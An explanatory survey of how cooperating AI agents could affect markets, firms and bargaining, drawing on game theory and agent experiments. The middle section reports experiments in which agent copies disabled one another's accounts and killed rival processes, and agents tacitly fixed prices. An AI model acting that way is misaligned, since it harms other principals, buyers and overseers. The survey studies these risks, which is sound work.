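# Large-scale consequences of cooperating AI agents for markets, institutions and social coordination

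## What cooperating AI agents are, and why cooperation can help or harm

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, such as searching, negotiating or paying, without approval at each step. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. For example, software that picks a pair of running shoes, negotiates the price and pays is an agent whose principal is the runner, while a chatbot that only lists shoes is not an agent. The shop can have an agent too, in which case the two programs can agree a sale without the runner and the shop communicating directly. The line between an agent and an ordinary AI system is blurry, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues acknowledge in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many agents interact. But the clear cases are enough to raise the main question of who benefits when agents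 cooperate and who outside the arrangement is harmed.

An agent can serve its principal badly, for instance by buying shoes in the wrong size. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call this a "vertical" problem, because one party's wishes clearly come first. "Horizontal" problems arise between principals who want different things, and making agents more obedient does not remove them. For example, buyers may have most reason to worry about a seller's agent that does exactly what the seller wants.

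### Cooperation and coordination

Cooperation means acting so that the members of a group do better together than they would if each pursued its own immediate gain. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why this is hard. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same bargain. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

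Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect alone), R (the reward for cooperating together), P (the punishment when both defect) and S (the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone). In any game with T > R > P > S, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

Suppose two boats fish the same lake, and each has an AI agent that sets its catch. If both agents keep to an agreed limit, the fish stock can recover. The payoffs below are invented and show each boat's profit relative to what it would earn if both overfished, with boat A's figure first.

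| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 5, 5 | −3, 7 |
| A breaks the limit | 7, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps the limit, A earns 7 by breaking it and 5 by keeping it. If B breaks the limit, A earns 0 by breaking it too and loses 3 by keeping it. A does better by breaking the limit in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both boats therefore break it and earn nothing, although each would earn 5 if both kept it. Mutual overfishing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone.

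Cooperation can last if the game has no fixed end. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on the first experiments with the game in the early 1950s, described a player who cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Two such players are in equilibrium if the future matters enough to them. If δ is the chance that another round follows, keeping the limit is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + …, which adds up to 5/(1 − δ), while breaking it is worth 7 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the limit is therefore better whenever δ is above 2/7, or about 29%, which is easily the case for two agents that meet every day.

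Coordination means making choices that fit together, whether or not the parties' interests conflict. The usual example is which side of the road to drive on. The philosopher David Lewis reduced such cases to a small game, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates: two players choose A or B, and each gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. Nobody is tempted to cheat, so the only difficulty is knowing which side the others will pick. One driver's announcement settles that, since nobody has a reason to lie about it. An announcement helps the boats much less, because each profits most by breaking a promise the other believed.

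Some coordination problems involve a conflict of interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of a dropped phone call. Whoever calls back pays for the call, so each person would rather wait for the other to do it. But each would rather pay than not talk, and if both call at once, both get a busy signal.

### Counting the people outside

A third party is anyone affected by an arrangement who has no part in making it. The boats' arrangement on the lake harms no third parties as long as the boats sell into a market too large for their catch to move the price.

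The same payoffs can arise in a market where two sellers stock the same good and an agent sets each seller's price. If the agents compete, the price falls to cost and eighteen buyers each take one unit. Suppose the agents instead hold a price floor of 1 above cost. Ten buyers still buy, so the sellers make 10, or 5 each. The other eight valued the good at an average of only 0.5 above cost, so they go without and lose 4 between them. Buyers as a group lose 14, of which 10 goes to the sellers and 4 goes to no one. To complete the payoff table, we assume that if only one seller undercuts the floor, that seller makes 7 and the other loses 3 on unsold stock.

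The two agents treat each other as the agents on the lake do. Each passes up a quick gain of 2 from cheating, and each principal ends with 5 instead of 0. Both arrangements are therefore worth 10 to the two principals together. When everyone affected is counted, the catch limit is still worth 10, but the price floor produces a net loss of 4. The same condition on δ applies, so whatever makes the agents reliable partners in conservation also makes them reliable partners in a cartel. Even a catch limit can act as a price floor, if the two boats are the only suppliers to a remote town and their agents set the limit lower than conserving the stock requires.

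The price floor is a case of collusion, which is cooperation among some parties at the expense of others whom a rule or institution exists to protect. Here, competition law exists to protect buyers. Dafoe and colleagues also give the examples of students who share answers during an exam and journal reviewers who ask authors for payment. Many definitions also require secrecy or intent to collude, but Hammond and colleagues point out that intent is hard to ascribe to simple software. Sellers' agents may not need to talk to each other to collude. In pricing experiments reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents with no private channel matched prices to the penny through a public listings board.

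An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on a third party and is not reflected in the price. Smoke from a factory is an externality for the neighbours, because the factory's customers do not pay for it. Not all harm to outsiders is an externality in this strict sense. The buyers' loss of 14 is not, because it reaches them through the price. Externalities can also be good. If the lake's recovery improves the fishing downstream, anglers there gain from a deal they had no part in. An agent can also impose an externality without cooperating with anyone. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and later cancels all but one. Its principal can put off choosing where to eat, while restaurants and other diners bear the cost.

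### Where the inquiry began, and three ways to fail

Researchers have studied groups of interacting programs since the 1970s. Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, named this area of research Cooperative AI in a paper for a workshop in December 2020. They argued that machine learning had focused too much on games like chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. By their rough count, 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning papers went to work on such games, compared with 2% in economics papers. Yet pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct games for two players with two options each, counting only differences in how the players rank the outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some common interest. Dafoe and colleagues wanted AI research to turn to the skills needed in such situations: understanding other parties,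 communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions.

They also hypothesized that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to leave the world better off. They reasoned that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller than that benefit. Gains in the ability to threaten or deceive, by contrast, should largely cancel out when everyone has them. They thought history supported the hypothesis, since larger cooperative structures have tended to outdo smaller, parasitic ones.

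The shop example shows how much depends on the phrase "widely shared". The side effect in that example is bigger than the benefit, 14 against 10. Two sellers with 5 each at stake will also find it easier to organise than eighteen buyers who lose at most 1 each. Cheap agents might change that by letting the buyers organise at almost no cost, or the sellers might get them first. Dafoe and colleagues treat the matter as an open question.

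Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, sort the possible failures by whether cooperation is desirable in the setting and whether the agents share a goal. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal, as when two careful drivers follow opposite conventions. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and it includes any outcome in which somebody could do better without anybody doing worse. The overfished lake is a conflict by this definition, even without violence. Collusion is cooperation in a setting where competition is wanted.

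To show miscoordination, the team trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Each model was competent by its own country's standards, but when paired in simulated emergencies, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs. Pairs of the same model without this training failed in 2 of 40.

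Anthropic's researchers produced a conflict by asking three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, telling each to use a different programming language without mentioning the others. Agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

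Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents become more capable, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because agents can use their skill for selfish aims as well as shared ones. The truces are partial evidence against that warning, at least for agents that turn out to have no real conflict of interest. However, agents built on the strongest models often locked their rivals out before making peace, and an agent whose principal gains from winning has less reason to stop.

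Fixing one failure may also make another more likely. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that training agents to work under a coordinating agent can make them defer to a group, which helps collusion, whereas training them to compete can produce exploitation and conflict. Testing agents one at a time therefore provides little information about how a group of them will behave. Lawyers have begun to use the same classification. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, treat miscoordination, conflict and collusion as market failures that could arise if agents negotiated licences for creative works, and propose legal and technical supervision to detect these failures early.

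### Why scale matters

Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, a thousand can form 499,500, and doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Most of these pairs will never interact, but the share that do could rise because a company can train a model once and run millions of copies of it, and software searches for partners far more cheaply than people do.

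Human review does not speed up in the same way. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each deal gets through 240 in an eight-hour day. If every pair among a thousand agents made one deal, that reviewer would need more than 2,000 working days to read them all, and would then have to work out which outsiders each deal affected. Anthropic argues more generally that people designed today's institutions assuming that oversight at human speed is enough. It warns that dealings between agents could outnumber dealings that involve people before anyone understands how to make them go well.

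All of this depends on sustained dealings among agents with separate goals, not just on a large number of agents. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that commercial chatbots serve billions of people but have no lasting relationships with one another and don't influence one another over time.

### How much agents were trading in late 2026

Judging by retail sales, AI agents seem to make very few purchases themselves. On Black Friday 2026, more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*).

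Larger published figures mostly measure shopping that involves AI, whether or not an agent makes the purchase. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that traffic from AI services to American retail sites rose 91% in a year, and that these visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, compared with 17% more likely a year earlier. But Adobe counts people clicking on links, so a person may still have made the purchase. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI, and that sales grew 69% faster at brands with AI shopping agents than at traditional retailers. Brands that adopt such agents early probably differ from the rest in other ways too, so the agents may explain only part of the faster growth.

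Meta's Muse placed 53% of the few orders that came from AI agents, according to data from the firm Forter reported in The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). If orders stay this concentrated as volumes grow, a lot of buying will go through a few models.

These figures don't cover agents that sell or agents that bargain with each other. They also don't show what agents could do if every shop gave them access, which platforms and agent makers dispute. Agents can already handle a purchase, but people still delegate only a tiny share of their purchases to them.

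### Four kinds of evidence

AI agents still trade so little that most claims about the effects of that trade don't come from observing real markets. Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions. If the payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S and the game is played once, rational players defect. No experiment could overturn that result, but a given market may not have those payoffs, and its players may not behave as the theory assumes. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the players did not settle into constant defection.

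In a simulation, researchers put actual AI models into an invented setting, as in the ambulance and programming tests. This can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it will be. Changing one condition at a time can also show what causes the behaviour. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on the same company's models. Lee and colleagues argue that no existing simulation amounts to a society of agents, because each lacks at least one feature they think a society needs: separate goals, shared rules, autonomy, or large numbers in sustained contact.

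In a pilot, agents act for real principals with real goods or money, on a small scale and usually with volunteers. In Anthropic's Project Deal, for example, agents traded belongings on behalf of the company's staff. Pilots show whether people are content with what agents do for them, but they are too small, and their participants too friendly, to show much about what happens once strangers have an incentive to exploit the system.

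Field data come from markets already running, so they are the only direct evidence of how large an effect is in practice. Their weakness is that it is hard to tell what caused a change, as with the brands whose sales grew 69% faster. Better field studies compare similar markets before and after a technology arrives. So far, most of these studies cover older pricing and trading programs, which are much simpler than agents built on current AI models, so their results apply to such agents only by analogy.

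## Cheaper search and contracting: markets and the boundaries of firms

Agents that find, negotiate and check deals at almost no cost would make markets cheaper to use. That could change what shoppers pay, and also which jobs companies do themselves, since companies exist partly because using a market is expensive.

### Why firms make some things and buy others

In the usual economic account, prices direct production. If one trade starts paying more, workers move into it. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase pointed out that this account fails inside a company, where a worker changes departments because a manager says so. He asked why companies exist if prices coordinate production so well.

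Coase argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Long-term contracts are also difficult because the buyer can't foresee exactly what it will need. Employment avoids this problem because the worker agrees to follow directions, within limits, in return for a wage, and the employer can fill in the details later. Economists now call the costs of using a market transaction costs. They include the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms, and checking and enforcing the deal.

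Suppose a bicycle maker can build a batch of wheels for 100 or buy one for 90. If finding a supplier, agreeing a contract and inspecting the wheels costs 20, buying costs 110 in total, so the firm builds its own. If agents cut these transaction costs to 5, buying costs 95 and the firm buys instead. The firm switches only if transaction costs fall below 10, the gap between the in-house cost and the market price, so a fall from 20 to 12 would not change its decision.

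The bicycle maker saves 5 on each batch, and the supplier wins an order. The firm's own wheel-builders are third parties to that deal, and the saving doesn't include any losses they bear if they can't find work that pays as well.

The in-house cost can fall too. Coase reasoned that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the open market. Firms will therefore be larger where organising costs less and managers make few mistakes. Agents that schedule and check work could help with both. If they cut the cost of building wheels from 100 to 93 while the cost of buying them falls to 95, the firm keeps its workshop. Under Coase's theory, then, agents will shrink firms only where they cut the cost of buying by more than the cost of managing.

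### The case for bigger markets

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, make the best-known case that agents will transform markets. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Transaction costs are largely the cost of human labour: learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring whether the other side complies.
2. Agents can do this labour at very little extra cost per task.
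3. People and firms will therefore make deals that were not worth the trouble before.
4. The point at which a firm prefers buying to making will shift.
5. Markets will be able to adopt rules that demand more information than people could supply by hand, such as a complete ranking of thousands of options.

A small calculation shows how much the second step could save a buyer. Suppose sellers' prices are spread evenly between 80 and 100, and the best quote so far is b. One more quote beats b with probability (b − 80)/20, and when it does, it saves (b − 80)/2 on average. The expected saving is therefore (b − 80)²/40, which is 2.5 if b is 90. A person whose time makes each quote cost 3 should stop there, and should accept anything below about 91. An agent that gets quotes for 0.1 each should hold out for 82, which takes ten quotes on average. Including the cost of searching, the buyer's expected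 total falls from about 91 to 82. This result depends on sellers leaving their prices unchanged and on the agent continuing to search.

Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, expect the biggest savings to come from communication. People stay with a mediocre tax preparer because they dread explaining their finances to a new one. If a consumer's assistant agent could pass the details to a firm's service agent, switching would take no effort. Agents would also make it easier to buy things whose details don't fit on a web form, such as catering for a party. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) models a buyer's inspection of a seller as a series of pass/fail tests, each with its own cost. A buyer can set a caterer aside after one failed test and come back if the others turn out worse.

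Better language skills deliver only part of the savings in search and contracting. Rothschild and colleagues distinguish "unscripted" dealings, in which agents can discuss anything, from "unrestricted" ones, in which any agent can deal with any other. AI progress makes unscripted dealings possible, but unrestricted ones depend on whether large platforms admit outside agents or operate as "walled gardens" like today's app stores. The owner of a walled garden can screen out fraud, but can also charge for entry and so keep much of the savings.

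*Going Headless?* (2026) illustrates the fourth step by applying Coase to companies that sell specialised AI products for fields such as accounting and law. Customers could always have bought the components separately, but they bought finished bundles because making the components work together cost more than the bundle's premium. Once agents can connect the components cheaply, customers have less reason to pay for a bundle, except where the components remain hard to assemble.

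### Costs that are not labour

The first premise is only partly true, because some transaction costs come from the parties' incentives and would remain even if negotiating were free. The economist Oliver Williamson, building on Coase, stressed investments that are worth much more inside one relationship than outside it. Suppose the wheel supplier must spend 30 on a mould that fits only this bicycle maker's design, and then 55 to produce each batch. Before buying the mould, it needs a price of at least 85 on a single batch. Afterwards, it does better to accept 60 than to walk away, and the bicycle maker, knowing this, can push for the lower price. Economists call this hold-up. A supplier that sees it coming may refuse the job or ask for guarantees, so the bicycle maker has a reason to own the mould and make the wheels itself. Agents could write contracts that cover more contingencies, but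 they could also get better at spotting when the other side has no better option.

*The Headless Firm* (2026) therefore predicts that firms will shrink unevenly. Work that depends on a company's own records, or on systems that are costly to replace, may stay in-house even if agents can do each task separately. Older research on business software fits this pattern. According to *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), it broadly supports the prediction that companies develop highly specific applications themselves and buy generic ones, although the choice also depends on how mature suppliers are and how hard quality is to measure.

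Cheaper contracting also doesn't remove a company's responsibility for the result. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) accepts that agents lower the cost of using markets, but notes that a company may have to defend what it buys as its own action. A bank that gets a credit assessment from an outside agent still has to justify a refusal to the customer, and a low price does little to make up for an assessment that nobody at the bank can explain.

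These objections narrow the fourth step but do not refute it. Standard parts, routine services and generic software are the most likely to move out of firms, because a buyer can specify them in advance and easily replace the supplier.

### What an agent has to know

The fifth step concerns matching markets, where people care whom they are matched with and price alone doesn't determine the match. The best-known rule for such markets is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each applicant applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. An employer can drop an applicant it has kept if one it prefers applies later, and the process ends when no rejected applicant has another choice to try. The result is stable, meaning that no applicant and employer would both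 prefer each other to their current matches. Applicants also can't gain by lying about their preferences.

Say two nurses, Ana and Ben, apply to two hospitals, East and West, that each have one post. Both nurses rank East first, and both hospitals prefer Ben. East holds Ben's application and rejects Ana's, so Ana applies to West and gets the job. Ana would rather be at East, but East doesn't want to swap Ben for her.

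Ranking two hospitals is easy, but nobody has time to rank thousands. Shahidi and colleagues say this is why most matching platforms use simple recommendations instead. They suggest that agents could infer a full ranking from a paragraph of text or from past choices. For instance, a house-hunter who keeps picking homes with large windows near parks probably likes light and greenery.

However, the rule works well only if the agents submit accurate rankings. Suppose Ben actually prefers West because of the shorter commute, but his agent misses this. With the correct ranking, Ben would have gone to West and Ana to East, so both nurses would have had their first choice. The mistake leaves them both with jobs they like less, even though Ana's agent did nothing wrong.

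Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge two sources of such mistakes: people can't fully state what they want, and agents misread what they do state. They expect the problem to be mild for someone selling a house, who cares about price and speed, and worse for someone buying one, who may care about schools, noise, layout and a dozen other things. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a related result by the economist Annie Liang. In Liang's model, "AI clones" can search an unlimited population for a partner but represent their humans slightly wrongly. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person. This undercuts the idea that unlimited search makes up for imperfect knowledge, though the result doesn't apply to simple purchases such as batteries.

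Hadfield and Koh argue that agents' mistakes would not affect prices in ordinary markets if the mistakes were independent, averaged out to zero and came from consumers too small to move prices. If many agents err in the same direction, prices start to reflect that shared error instead of what people want. Experiments can measure whether agents do err in the same direction.

### Whether agents find the better offer

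Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating, and the customer's agent had to search, ask questions, collect offers and pay. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If the average price is 20, paying 18 for the right meal gains 22, while paying 15 for a meal at a restaurant without outdoor seating loses 15. The cheapest offer is often a bad one, and the agent has to ask questions to find out whether it is.

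When the simulation gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. When agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models still did better than a buyer who picked the cheapest matching menu without knowing about amenities. So agents obtained useful information by talking to each other.

Longer lists of options left customers worse off. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A buyer who can ignore bad options should never lose from having more of them. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and all the models strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60–100% of the time and the third almost never.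 Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding quickly gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The search rule above called for about ten quotes, but these agents mostly stopped at one. If real agents behave like this, good restaurants that answer slowly will lose customers, and businesses will spend money on speed that they could have spent on food.

Training may fix some of this. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent facing three buyers who opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. The untrained agent pursued the buyer who bid $10.50 and never approached the others, one of whom had a budget of $40.11. After reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and is rewarded for good results, the agent quoted all three buyers the list price of $34.99 before choosing.

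*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI agents choose between products. The agents shopped on a mock retail site where positions, prices, ratings and labels were shuffled at random, so that any change in what they bought had a known cause. They favoured lower prices and higher ratings, as a sensible shopper would, but a product's position also strongly affected their choices. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product chosen 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. For that model and GPT-4.1, moving up from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of the price. An "Overall Pick" label from the platform raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it slightly.

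Telling the agents to ignore position did little, and the bias persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. The experiment shows that whoever orders the list keeps much of their influence over purchases when agents do the shopping. People also favour the top of a page, so this bias isn't evidence that agents choose worse than people do. Sellers can influence agents too, through product descriptions. When another AI model rewrote one product's description without inventing any features, that product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but a few had very large ones, including a 21.8-point gain for a mousepad.

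*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) finds the same problems in a more varied form. It gave 28 models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels. Five of the models, all small, took the first option at least 88% of the time, whatever it was. The rest weighed price and quality, but very differently. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and the much smaller Phi-4 Mini at $393. Models in the same family also differed. GPT-5.4 was willing to pay $107 for an extra point of review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest in the family, was willing to pay $500. Neither figure is wrong in itself, since some travellers want the better room. But the traveller hadn't expressed a preference, so the amount spent depended on which model did the booking.

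Some position bias also persists among models that do compare options. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents picked the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when they had little else to go on. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' choices are strongly biased even without the limits on time and patience that usually explain position bias in people. However, *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that position effects were concentrated among models set to reason less. A principal may therefore be able to get a more careful choice by paying for more computation, which raises the transaction cost.

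The second premise holds up reasonably well for the cost of search but less well for its quality. Agents can search for very little, but an agent that stops at the first offer saves its principal time without getting the lower price that cheap search is supposed to bring. The models that performed worst in these tests are mostly small or date from 2025.

### How sellers respond

Sellers of the same product mostly kept charging different prices after the internet made prices easier to compare, although many economists had expected those differences to disappear. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that people's time became more valuable as technology improved, so even a quick search took valuable time. If that is right, AI agents could narrow the differences, because their time costs little. But Shahidi and colleagues also give two other reasons why prices could stay spread out or even rise.

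Better matching can weaken competition. Suppose two shops sell mugs that cost them 5 each. A buyer would pay 20 for one design and 12 for the other, but can't tell which shop has which. Each mug is then worth 16 to the buyer on average, the shops undercut each other down to 5, and the buyer gains 11. If agents reveal the match to everyone, the shop with the less-preferred design can still go no lower than 5, which would leave the buyer with a gain of 7. The other shop can therefore charge just under 13 and make the sale. The total gain rises from 11 to 15 because the buyer gets the preferred design, but the buyer's share falls to just over 7. Agents could prevent this by keeping their principals' tastes private, but sellers then couldn't tailor products to those tastes.

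The other reason is that sellers can make prices harder to compare. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated this in a car-rental market where language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six sellers. The sellers charged about $70 a day for cars that cost them $80, and made up the difference with a refuelling fee and an optional extra that renters paid for unless they cancelled it in time. Half the renters then received assistants, which could cancel the extra online but couldn't fill the tank. Assistants with permission to act raised the share of timely cancellations from 36% to 97%.

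When sellers' behaviour was held fixed, these assistants saved their users $13.70 a day. Once sellers could respond, they raised the daily rate, and the saving shrank to $8.70. Of that, $3.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and paid $120 for taxis. Sellers could do little to reduce this part of the saving, because it came from completing the booking rather than avoiding a fee.

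Economic theory predicts that renters without assistants, the third parties here, will bear a cost. If each customer's fees bring in about $10 above cost and half the customers stop paying them, a seller must raise its daily rate by $5 to break even. Customers without assistants then pay both the higher rate and the fees. In a version of the market with simple rules in place of language models, this burden was $3.60 a day. In the full simulation it was only $0.38, with a margin of error that included zero, because sellers cut their fees as they raised their rates and everyone benefited from the cuts.

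That is encouraging, but the simulated renters read the small print on 82.5% of days, while tracking of real shoppers shows that only 0.1% to 1% open a software licence. Sellers facing less attentive customers would have more reason to keep their fees. Huang and Xiao found that the effect on renters without assistants depended on how the sellers set fees, not on the assistants' abilities.

Sellers could also block the assistants. When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, assisted renters cancelled in time in at most 13% of cases. An agent that can make phone calls would get past that barrier, but the seller would still have a reason to create another. Sellers who profit from transaction costs can therefore restore some of the costs that agents remove. Agents that are cheap to run may also create new transaction costs, for example by flooding employers with applications.

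### Whether agents can organise one another cheaply

Whether firms shrink depends on the cost of organising work as well as the cost of buying it. Anthropic's experiments offer some early evidence about groups of agents working together. In one, 45 agents built on the company's Claude Mythos Preview model looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They had identical instructions and a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings before a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned parts of the same projects.

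The group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but the group also processed 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) against the independent agents' 6.5 million. That is about 100,000 tokens per flaw for the group and 310,000 for the independent agents. The independent agents had to search the core code, however, while about half of the group's flaws lay outside it. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw when only flaws in the core code are counted. Much of the group's lead therefore came from running longer and being free to choose where to look. That freedom was still useful, since the group's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a company that wanted the most complete list would use both methods.

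Agents can easily divide up a search for flaws, because a flaw that one agent misses doesn't spoil another's work. In Anthropic's other, harder test, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Some groups received only a general instruction to form teams. Others received a list of roles, such as programming, art and play-testing, or had one agent as chief executive to assign the work. The prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace too fast for human players.

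The choice of model mattered more. In groups of 80, agents built on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents built on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only agents built on Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

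The chief executive in this experiment is the nearest thing to Coase's manager, who directs work so that nobody has to bargain over it. Appointing a chief executive didn't produce a good game, but a 12-hour test on a task for which the models have poor taste can't show that hierarchy never helps agents. Anthropic suggests one reason human ways of organising may not carry over to agents. People hold long meetings before they start work because talking costs less than doing the work twice. For an agent, explaining the background to a task costs about as much as doing the task. If that remains true, dividing a job among many agents will save time but not much money, whether they work for one firm or trade in a market.

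## How agents divide the gains from a deal

Easier search can bring a buyer and a seller together, but they still have to agree on a price. Suppose Maya would pay up to $100 for Tom's used bicycle, and Tom would accept anything from $60 up. These limits are their reservation prices. The surplus, or total gain from the trade, is the $40 difference. At a price of $65, Maya gains $35 and Tom gains $5, while at $90, Maya gains $10 and Tom gains $30. The total is the same at any price between the two limits, so haggling within that range only changes how they divide it.

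Tom and Maya can also lose the whole $40 by haggling. If Tom won't go below $95 and Maya won't go above $65, there is no sale. An agent that accepts any offer within its principal's limit will rarely lose a deal this way, but it will often get a smaller share than an agent that holds out for more and risks getting nothing. Researchers therefore measure how much of the available surplus the parties realise separately from how they split it.

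### Why patience pays

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of how two rational people would divide a surplus. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer in the next round. The rounds can go on forever, but a gain is worth less to each player the later it arrives. Each player has a discount factor, which is the fraction of its value that a gain keeps when it arrives one round later. With a discount factor of 0.90, $10 in the next round is worth $9 now.

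Call the discount factors δ1 for the player who makes the first offer and δ2 for the other. Let x be the share that the first player keeps when proposing, and y the share that the second player would keep when proposing. A proposer offers just enough to make waiting pointless. The second player could refuse and get y a round later, which is worth δ2y today, so the first player must offer that much: 1 − x = δ2y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = δ1x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

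x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

If both discount factors are 0.99, the first player gets 50.3%, a slight advantage for going first. If the first player's is 0.99 and the second player's is 0.90, the first player gets 0.10/0.109, or about 92%. The patient player still gets about 91% if the impatient one goes first. For the bicycle, if Tom can wait and Maya needs to ride to work on Monday, the price will be about $97. In this model, the second player accepts the first offer without any waiting, because both players can work out what would happen otherwise.

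### Whether fast agents change who wins

In Rubinstein's model, patience remains an advantage when agents do the bargaining. Agents are limited mostly by computing power rather than time, but the people they represent still lose by waiting. A buyer who needs a bicycle by Monday still needs it by then, however fast her agent negotiates. Suppose the patient principal has a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the impatient one has 0.90, and their agents exchange offers every second. A one-second delay reduces the gains so little that going first gives almost no advantage. The patient side's share approaches r2/(r1 + r2), where r1 and r2 are the rates at which the patient and impatient principals' gains shrink over time. With these numbers, the patient side still gets about 91% rather than half.

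Computing costs could change the result more. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each player a fixed sum, as a round of computation would. The player with the lower cost takes the whole surplus if it goes first. If it goes second, it gets everything except an amount equal to its own cost for one round. Even a one-cent difference in costs produces this split. The result is too extreme to be a forecast, since it assumes that both sides know each other's costs and reason perfectly about them. But it suggests that where computing costs matter more than delay, the advantage would shift from parties that can wait to parties whose agents cost less to run.

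*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested how patience affects the way agents split a surplus, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product and a seller who didn't had to agree on a quantity and a payment. In the main tests, the prompts told both agents both discount factors. When the buyer was less patient, with a discount factor of 0.4 against the seller's 0.9, the buyer should in theory have received about 13% of the surplus but received 40.2%. With the discount factors reversed, the buyer should have received about 91% but received 70.9%. Patience helped, as predicted, but the agents stayed closer to an even split than rational players would.

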